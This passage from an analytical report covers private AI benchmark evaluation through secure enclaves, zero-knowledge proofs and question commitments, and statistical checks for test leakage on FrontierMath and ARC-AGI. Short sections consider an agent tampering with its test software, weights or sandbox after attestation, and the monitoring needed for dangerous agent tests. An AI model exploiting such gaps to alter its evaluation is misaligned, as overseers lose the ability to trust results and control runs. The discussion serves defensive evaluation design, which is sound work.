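In 2025, Schnabl and colleagues described the lack of support for multiple GPUs as a limit of the technology. Trask and colleagues name large clusters of protected H100 and B200 chips as their next goal, so nobody in the pilot had tested a model on such a cluster by August 2026. The measured overhead of 1% may not hold for a cluster, because chips that share a model constantly exchange data, and encrypting that traffic could slow them considerably more than encrypting one chip's memory.

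A cluster also gives an observer more to watch. In 2024, Trask and colleagues warned that the timing of messages between GPUs could reveal proprietary information about a model, and left the problem for future work. The same timing could reveal details of the test, such as how long each question was or how much reasoning it required. Those details might help a developer recognise a test it had seen before, though they would not be enough to reconstruct a question.

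Until enclaves work across clusters of chips, an evaluator could test a compressed version of a large model on fewer chips. In the Cambridge design, the enclave compresses the weights itself and publishes a signed record linking the compressed version to the original. A user can then be sure that the tested model came from the full one, but not that it performs equally well.

For now, legal agreements and code review are probably a greater obstacle than hardware. Trask and colleagues identify them as the main bottleneck and want to replace most of that work with standard, automatic checks. NIST, the US standards institute, may help. Its *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) states that the joint research will use PySyft and inform voluntary standards and recommendations for measuring AI systems. The announcement names no model or developer, and its one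 example of what to measure is AI's effect on the workforce and productivity, not dangerous capabilities. But if the work leads to a standard contract and a standard set of approved software, an evaluator could reuse them with every developer instead of negotiating each test separately.

### Agents that need tools

An enclave is easiest to use for question-and-answer tests, where the model needs nothing from outside. In other tests, an AI agent may need to run programs, search the web or attack a practice network. Each search query could carry part of the test out of the enclave.

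The evaluator can put some tools inside the enclave. A coding test needs only a programming environment and hidden checks, and a cybersecurity test could use a simulated network of virtual machines if the enclave has enough memory. A test that requires the live internet can't stay fully private in an enclave. The evaluator could load a saved collection of web pages instead, but this would make the test somewhat less realistic.

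Agents also make code harder to review. Before a test, both sides can inspect the fixed programs they upload, but an agent writes new programs while it works. Restricting these programs to the approved list of operations would severely limit what the agent can do. Instead, the enclave needs an inner sandbox where the agent can run whatever it writes but can't reach the network or the software that records the results. Schnabl and colleagues use this kind of sandbox to stop malicious code in the model or the test from interfering with the rest of the enclave.

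Trask and colleagues speculate that attestation could help with advanced models, because if a model tampered with its test software, its weights or its sandbox, the fingerprint would no longer match and the machine would stop. The attestation they describe doesn't obviously do this. Each layer takes the next layer's fingerprint as the software loads, so a model that exploited a bug an hour later could change the program in memory without changing the original fingerprint. The enclave would have to keep checking its software during the test to catch that.

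Privacy also makes a dangerous test harder to supervise. When the UK institute's agents attacked real organisations in July 2026, unusual data transfers alerted its staff. Inside an enclave, the developer can't watch the test, and the cloud host can see only encrypted traffic. The evaluator therefore has to build monitoring and a way to stop the run into the approved code. A developer asked to put a model without safeguards into an enclave would be right to insist on both, and on a limit to the number of prompts.

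### What zero-knowledge proofs would add

A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A developer could use one to prove that a model with a particular fingerprint gave the published answers, while keeping the weights secret. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that does this for many kinds of model.

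The developer first publishes a hash of the weights. For each question, it runs the model and produces a proof that weights with that hash turn this input into this output. Anyone can check the proof quickly without seeing the weights. If a customer suspects that the developer has switched to a cheaper model, they can challenge it to prove an answer they received. Because proofs are slow to calculate, the developer can send an answer immediately and its proof later, which South and colleagues call "predict, then prove". It can save computing by proving only the answers that customers challenge.

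A proof tied to a model's weights would show which version earned a score, which other methods often leave unclear. OpenAI's o3 scored differently in December 2024 and April 2025 partly because the model had changed, and outsiders could not verify which version had earned which score. Such a proof would have shown whether the released model was the one OpenAI had tested, but not which settings or scaffold OpenAI had used unless it covered those too.

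Zero-knowledge proofs wouldn't keep an evaluator's questions from the developer, however. The developer has to run the model on the questions to produce the proofs, so it needs the questions in readable form. South and colleagues discuss private benchmarks, but the company that calculates the proof can still see the benchmark their system hides from the public. An evaluator that wants both secrecy and proof would have to combine zero-knowledge proofs with an enclave or multi-party computation.

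Generating the proofs is also far too slow for current models. For nanoGPT, a toy language model with about 250,000 parameters, one proof took 2,781 seconds (about 46 minutes) and required a 219-gigabyte key. Each token needs its own proof, so proving a 100-token answer would take more than three days on one machine, although several machines could share the work. Llama2-7B has roughly 28,000 times as many parameters as nanoGPT. Checking a proof took less than 3 seconds, so the developer would do nearly all the computing.

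An enclave can provide a similar record much more efficiently, if the reader trusts the hardware. In the Cambridge design, the enclave computes hashes of the weights, the questions and the marking code, signs them together with the score, and publishes the signed record in a public log. When a customer later uses the model inside another enclave, that enclave checks that the weights have the same hash. The pilot's paper describes fingerprints for the software but no such public record for the weights, so outsiders can't confirm that the Gemini model tested is the one Google sells.

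The evaluator may also have to show that the test was fair. A developer whose model scores badly on a secret test can reasonably ask whether the questions were any good, or whether the evaluator swapped in harder ones. Rajore and colleagues suggest that the evaluator publish a cryptographic commitment to each question before the test. Nobody can read the question from the commitment, and the evaluator can't change the question later. An independent checker then picks some commitments at random, and the evaluator reveals only those questions. If fewer than 95% of the questions were sound, 100 random checks would find no faulty ones less than 1% of the time. Fewer checks are needed when more of the questions are faulty. In a test like the original FrontierMath, where 42% of the problems had errors, ten random checks would miss every faulty problem about once in 230 attempts, assuming that the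 checker could recognise an error.

The developer also needs to know that the evaluator used those same questions in the test. With multi-party computation, the evaluator would have to supply a zero-knowledge proof of this. An enclave can check the questions against the published commitments itself and run the test only if they match.

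## Checking afterwards whether exposure changed the scores

Most published scores come from tests run through an API rather than in enclaves or on offline machines, so anyone checking whether a leak inflated a score has to look for signs of it in the results. The usual method is to compare a model's score on questions its developer had with its score on questions the developer did not have. Epoch AI can do this with FrontierMath because OpenAI, which commissioned the problems, did not receive all the solutions.

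### GPT-5.4 Pro with and without the solutions

Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives separate scores for problems whose solutions OpenAI had and problems whose solutions Epoch had withheld. Tiers 1–3, the main part of the benchmark, then contained 290 unpublished problems, and OpenAI had the solutions to 237 of them. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of those 237 and 42% of the other 53.

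A leak would produce a gap in this direction, but the withheld group is small. The standard error of a gap between groups of n₁ and n₂ questions is √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)), where p is the overall score. For a score of 50%, the standard error is about 7.6 points. If having the solutions made no difference, a gap of at least 10 points in either direction would still occur by chance about 19% of the time (a p-value of 0.19). Epoch AI was right to call the difference statistically insignificant.

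The result doesn't rule out an effect of exposure on OpenAI's scores either, because the comparison could easily miss a real one. The true gap would have to be about 21 points for Epoch to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% threshold. Dividing the same 290 problems evenly between the two groups would have lowered that to about 16 points. Detecting a 10-point gap would take roughly 390 problems in each group.

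A simple calculation shows how much memorising these gaps would require. Suppose a model can solve a share p of the problems by itself and has memorised a share f of the exposed solutions, regardless of the problems' difficulty. Memorising helps only with problems it would otherwise fail, so its score on the exposed problems is p + f(1 − p), and the gap is f(1 − p). If p is 42%, a gap of 10 points requires f to be about 17%, and a gap of 21 points requires about 37%. The comparison would therefore reliably detect memorisation by OpenAI's model only if it had memorised more than a third of the solutions.

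For Tiers 1–3, the comparison tests only the effect of having the solutions, because OpenAI had the statements of all 290 problems. If the company had paid mathematicians to solve the 53 problems whose solutions it lacked, or trained its model on problems resembling the whole set, both scores would have risen and nobody could have detected this from the gap between them.

### A gap in the wrong direction

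Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, should allow a better comparison. OpenAI received 28 of the tier's 48 unpublished problems with their solutions, and Epoch did not give it the statements or solutions of the other 20. The table adds earlier results from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. The p-values come from Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups.

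| Model | Solved of the 28 OpenAI had | Solved of the 20 withheld | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, two runs combined | 3 (11%) | 5 (25%) | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 5 (18%) | 10 (50%) | 0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 7 (25%) | 11 (55%) | 0.07 |

All three models did better on the problems OpenAI lacked, the opposite of what we would expect from a leak. Epoch AI described the GPT-5.2 Pro result as "no evidence of over-fitting", which is fair. But having the solutions shouldn't make a model worse, so something else probably caused the gap and could be hiding a smaller effect from a leak. Most likely, the withheld problems happen to be easier for these models. The three results add little support to one another because all the models took the same 48 problems.

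Epoch could check this explanation with a model from another developer. If Claude also does about 30 points better on the withheld problems, they are probably easier, and Epoch could subtract Claude's gap from the OpenAI model's. If the two models are equally strong and their results on individual problems have a correlation of 0.5, the difference between their gaps has the same standard error as one gap, so the subtraction doesn't make the estimate less precise. Epoch tested Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Grok 4 Heavy alongside GPT-5 Pro, but in these posts it reported scores on the withheld problems separately only for OpenAI's models.

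OpenAI's servers have also received the statements of the 20 withheld problems. Epoch tested GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro by entering the problems on the ChatGPT website, so the servers had received all 48 statements at least twice before Epoch tested GPT-5.4 Pro. Epoch then ran another version of GPT-5.4 ten more times on Tier 4. The solutions to the 20 problems are still unexposed unless Epoch sent them somewhere else.

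### What the June 2026 corrections changed

All these comparisons used FrontierMath problems, many of which Epoch AI later found to be faulty. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and the final figure was 42%. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch AI corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1–3 and removed 5. In Tier 4, it corrected 12 and removed 7, so 19 of the original 50 were faulty. If most of those 19 were among the 28 problems that OpenAI had, the errors alone could explain why its models seemed to do worse on those 28.

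For problems where only the reference answer was wrong, Epoch could regrade the models' old answers without sending anything to a developer. It would have to leave out problems whose statements had changed.

The review itself may have exposed the test. Epoch's notice doesn't name the AI that helped with the review. If it was a commercial model, its developer probably received problems together with their solutions, possibly including the withheld ones. An evaluator that checks its questions this way should name the model and assume its developer has seen the questions.

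Results on the corrected problems do little to settle whether the solutions helped OpenAI. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports similar rankings but higher scores throughout. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored highest, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. Anthropic had no special access to the solutions, so a model can evidently rank first without them. That makes OpenAI's high scores less suspicious, but it doesn't show what its models would have scored without the solutions.

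Since then, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* has reported a score of 98% on Tier 4, or about 40 of the 41 remaining unpublished problems, which leaves almost no room for a gap. Under the simple model, a system that could solve 90% of the problems by itself would gain less than 2 points from memorising 17% of the solutions. The results page for the corrected version also doesn't give separate scores for shared and withheld problems. The older runs are therefore a better place to look for signs of leakage in FrontierMath.

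A rise in score between the two versions is not evidence of leakage either. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article from an AI consultancy, lists GPT-5.5 at about 35% on the old Tier 4 and 72.5% on the new one, and attributes most of the rise to the corrections. But 35% of the old version's 48 problems is about 17. Even if GPT-5.5 gained all 12 corrected problems, it would reach only 29 of the new version's 41, or 71%. The two figures come from different leaderboards, and different settings or luck probably contributed to the rise. Luck can matter a lot on a test this small. GPT-5 Pro solved six Tier 4 problems in each of two runs, but only four were the same in both.

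### Wrong answers as evidence

Errors in an answer key can help detect a leak. A model that has memorised a faulty solution will tend to repeat the wrong answer, while one that solves the problem correctly will be marked wrong. Scores rose after the corrections, which suggests that models had often given right answers that the old key rejected. This is weak evidence against widespread memorising.

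Epoch AI could make this much more precise by counting how often OpenAI's models gave the old wrong answers in earlier runs. It would need to do the same count for other companies' models, because an author and a model can make the same natural mistake. One contributor told Epoch that models probably fail his problem because they make a plausible assumption without trying to prove it. But if only OpenAI's models repeated an arbitrary wrong number, that would be hard to explain innocently.

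An evaluator could also plant wrong answers, for example in 20 of the solutions it gives a sponsor. If the sponsor's model has memorised 17% of the solutions, the chance that it repeats none of the 20 wrong answers is 0.83²⁰, or about 2%. The comparison of shared and withheld problems would detect the same amount of memorising only about a quarter of the time. The contract would have to allow planted errors, since the sponsor is paying for correct solutions. A developer that checks the solutions before training on them would find the errors, and the method can't detect the use of questions without their solutions.

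### How much copies in the training data raise a score

A model's score doesn't necessarily rise when a test question appears in its training data. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect with MATH, a public benchmark whose test set has 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. They trained small language models of 34 million to 344 million parameters from scratch on text containing 0 to 3,162 copies of the test set.

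Up to ten copies of the test made little difference to the scores, while about 100 copies raised them sharply. The models had memorized solutions but had not learned to do the mathematics. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed only the numbers, scores fell back to roughly zero, the same as for models that had never seen the test.

The test set has about 1.4 million tokens, so 100 copies make up around 2% of the 6.9 billion tokens used to train the largest model, which is a very large share. A private test that slipped once into the main training data of a commercial model would make up a far smaller share, and the experiment suggests that the model's score would hardly change. But larger models gained more from the same number of copies, and all the models in the study were tiny by commercial standards. Developers also use much smaller datasets in the later stages of training,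 where a few hundred leaked questions could affect scores more.

Exposure too slight to change a score may still be detectable. Language models assign a probability to each next word, so researchers can measure how predictable a text is to a model. Schaeffer and colleagues estimate by extrapolation that a single copy of the test in the training data made the solutions more predictable to almost all the models than any amount of clean training would have. They acknowledge that this may conflict with earlier work, which found that models memorise little from a single exposure to a text. Further training on fresh text weakened the effect of the copies.

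Temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, had a large effect on recitation. Raising it from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of models trained on few copies, but cut those of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, because one wrong word can derail a memorised solution. Accuracy fell most on long solutions. The largest model, when trained on 316 copies, lost about 45% of its accuracy on solutions of up to 100 tokens and nearly all of it on solutions of 400 tokens.

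An evaluator could therefore run a test at two temperatures and look for an unusually large drop in the score, if the developer lets customers change the setting. The evaluator would have to send every question twice, and the method works less well when answers are short. A FrontierMath answer is often a single integer, which a model could recall at any temperature after pages of reasoning in its own words.

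Evaluators should also check their marking software before drawing conclusions from a change in scores. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a widely used program scored MATH's own reference solutions at only about 70%, and they worked with its developers to fix it.

### Fresh questions, marker strings and recited text

The rewording experiment suggests that an evaluator can check for exposure with little effort by changing the numbers in a test's questions and seeing whether the score falls. This can detect memorised text, but a model that has learned the method behind a leaked question will also solve the altered version. To detect that, the evaluator needs new questions on other problems of the same difficulty. With 300 old questions and 300 new ones, the evaluator could reliably detect a gap of about 11 percentage points at a score of 50%.

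Making the new questions as difficult as the old ones is the hardest part. To check this, the evaluator can give both sets to people, or run them offline on open-weight models released before the old questions were first used. If their scores are no lower on the new set, a commercial model's lower score on it may mean that exposure raised its score on the old set. The comparison works properly only once per developer, because the first run exposes the new questions too.

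Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test of 68 mathematical problems that were all unsolved in August 2026, so no model trained before then can have learned a solution. Once people or AI systems publish solutions, Epoch can remove the problems that were solved before a model's training data ends and compare all models on the rest. This depends on developers honestly reporting when their training data ends, and the test shrinks as mathematicians solve more of the problems.

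GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 Erdős problems in Epoch's benchmark run, and the other four models solved none. The gap between this result and Astra's 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 is not evidence that Tier 4 leaked, because the Erdős problems are much harder and require a proof that a computer can check. A fresh test can't serve as a control for an old one if the two differ in difficulty.

A marker string, also called a canary, is a long random code that an evaluator puts in its test files. If a model can complete the code when given the first half, its training data almost certainly included the file or something copied from it. The code also lets a careful developer find and remove the file. But a developer could remove the code and keep the questions. API prompts also don't contain the code unless the evaluator adds it to each one, which would show the developer that the prompts belong to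 a test.

An evaluator can also give a model the first half of a question and see whether it writes the rest word for word. Success is strong evidence that the model has seen the text, but failure is only weak evidence that it hasn't, because developers train models not to recite their training data, and a model may have learned an answer without memorizing the question's wording.

Other methods use the probabilities a model assigns to words. Schaeffer and colleagues cite several that reorder, rephrase or repeat a benchmark's problems. A model that was trained on a test file in its original order will tend to assign higher probabilities to the questions in that order than in a shuffled one. Comparing the two orders works for a leaked file but not for prompts that a developer logged one at a time in random order. It also requires word probabilities, which many closed models' APIs don't provide.

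These text-based checks show whether a model was exposed to the test, but not whether its score rose as a result, because a model may reproduce a question it still can't solve.

### How ARC Prize watches for leaks

The ARC Prize Foundation compares models' scores on its public puzzles with their scores on its semi-private ones. A model that has practised on the public puzzles should score higher on them. If the gap narrows over time, ARC Prize treats that as a possible sign that the semi-private puzzles have leaked or that developers have overfitted to them.

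The foundation also requires the two scores to agree before it accepts a result from an outside team:

| Version | Harder set, according to the foundation | Largest accepted gap |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Semi-private | 10 points |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Nearly equal | 3 points |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Public | 15 points |

This rule mainly catches systems that have overfitted to the public puzzles and do badly on the others. A leak of the semi-private set could bring the two scores closer together, so the system would pass. The 3-point limit for ARC-AGI-2 is also smaller than the differences that ordinarily arise by chance. If a system solved half the puzzles on average, its scores on two equally hard sets of 120 would differ by more than 3 points about 64% of the time. Matching the puzzles carefully would lower that figure somewhat, but many systems with no leak or overfitting would still fail.

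For ARC-AGI-3, the warning sign is reversed. A leak would widen the gap between the two sets of scores, because the foundation now expects higher scores on the semi-private games than on the public ones. An evaluator would need to know how large the gap should be without a leak, but the foundation's documents are inconsistent about which set is harder. The gap also stops being useful for detecting leaks when scores are near the maximum, because every model then does well on both sets whether or not anything leaked. GPT-6 Astra has already reached 99.9% on the semi-private games in one set-up.

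If the foundation has reason to believe that someone targeted its unpublished puzzles, it will investigate, and it may remove the scores, say so publicly and ban the offender. Its policy sets no standard of proof. Statistical evidence is usually weak, so the foundation would probably need something more direct, such as an employee's account or a model reproducing one of the puzzles.

### Leaked questions or practice on similar ones

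A developer can raise its score without having any of the private questions, by training on many similar ones. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper distinguishes task-specific overfitting, which is preparing a system for the particular games it is then tested on, from domain-specific overfitting, which is preparing it for that kind of game in general. To illustrate the task-specific kind, the foundation released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human players' moves.

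The two leave different patterns in the results:

| Comparison | If the questions leaked | If the model practised on similar ones |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen questions from the same test | Score falls | Score stays high |
| The same questions with new wording or numbers | Score falls if the model memorised the text | Score stays high |
| A different test of the same ability | Score falls | Score falls if the practice was narrow |

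*ARC Prize 2025* reports that Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's colour code without being prompted, which is a sign of practice with ARC's format and not of leaked puzzles. The foundation could test how much this knowledge helps by changing which number stands for which colour, so that 3 might mean magenta instead of green. Most puzzles would be just as hard for a person, so a lower score would suggest that the model relied on ARC's usual format. But the changed puzzles would go through the same API, and any log of them would still reveal the logic of the originals.

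The dispute over Claude Opus 5 shows how hard it is to tell whether practice or general improvement raised a model's score. In July 2026, the model scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, almost four times the previous record of 7.8%, set by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize attributed the gain to stronger logical reasoning. However, as The Decoder pointed out, Anthropic had developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, and could have trained it on similar games.

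Guanghan Ning tested Opus 5 on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games. It scored 43.4, a statistical tie with Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5, and its improvement over Opus 4.8 was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thought this pattern was consistent with training on the genre, though the Witness results couldn't establish what data Anthropic had used.

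Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that the familiar game might not test novelty, and that one bad result could be an isolated lapse. Opus 4.8 had also outscored Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games, although its total score was far lower. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved across Witness more broadly, though by much less than on ARC-AGI-3.

The sizes of the two improvements are a poor guide to whether exposure changed the scores, because ARC-AGI-3 squares a model's efficiency relative to a person's when scoring a level. A model that needs four times as many moves as a person gets 6.25% for a level, and one that needs twice as many gets 25%, so halving the number of moves quadruples the score. A modest improvement in skill could therefore raise a model's score much more on ARC-AGI-3 than on a test that scores differently.

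Software settings can also change scores substantially without any new training. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* attributes the higher scores to letting its models keep their earlier reasoning and to condensing long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's score in the foundation's standard set-up ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much reasoning the model used. These settings don't explain why Opus 5 beat GPT-5.6 Sol in the official test, but they show that scores can triple without a leak or special training.

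Practice on similar games plausibly explains part of Opus 5's score, and Ning's tests give this some support, but a handful of games is too few to show how much it explains. Detailed results from more unfamiliar games, which Kamradt suggested, would help most, especially if Ning and ARC Prize chose the games before seeing any model's scores. Nothing in the dispute suggests that semi-private games leaked.

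### What to publish beside a score

A reader can't make any of these comparisons without knowing what the developer had access to. Epoch AI published the most informative notice about FrontierMath with the GPT-5.4 results. Epoch stated who funded the benchmark, how many problems and solutions OpenAI could access in each tier, how the model scored on each group of problems, and that it had tested the model before release. Readers could use the counts and scores to calculate the standard error themselves.

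Epoch AI is also unusually open about failed runs. It reported that, when testing Gemini 3 Pro, it retried questions at least ten times after connection errors and marked 10 of the 290 as wrong when they still failed. The score may therefore be up to 3 points too low, and Google's servers may have received some of the questions many times.

Even the GPT-5.4 notice leaves out several facts that affect how much protection the test had. An evaluator should also publish:

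- the developer's terms for storing and using the prompts on the date of the test
- how many times the developer's earlier models had received the same questions
- the margin of error on any gap between exposed and withheld questions, and the smallest gap the test could reliably detect
- the same split for at least one other developer's model
- how many versions of the model it tested
- any other AI that received the questions or answers, including those used for marking and checking

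The notice should keep its date and stay attached to the version of the test it describes. When Epoch corrected FrontierMath, it kept the old results on a separate page with a list of changes, so readers can still tell which problems a score came from. An evaluator may learn of a leak or a faulty answer key months later, and should then add this information to the notices for both the old and new scores.
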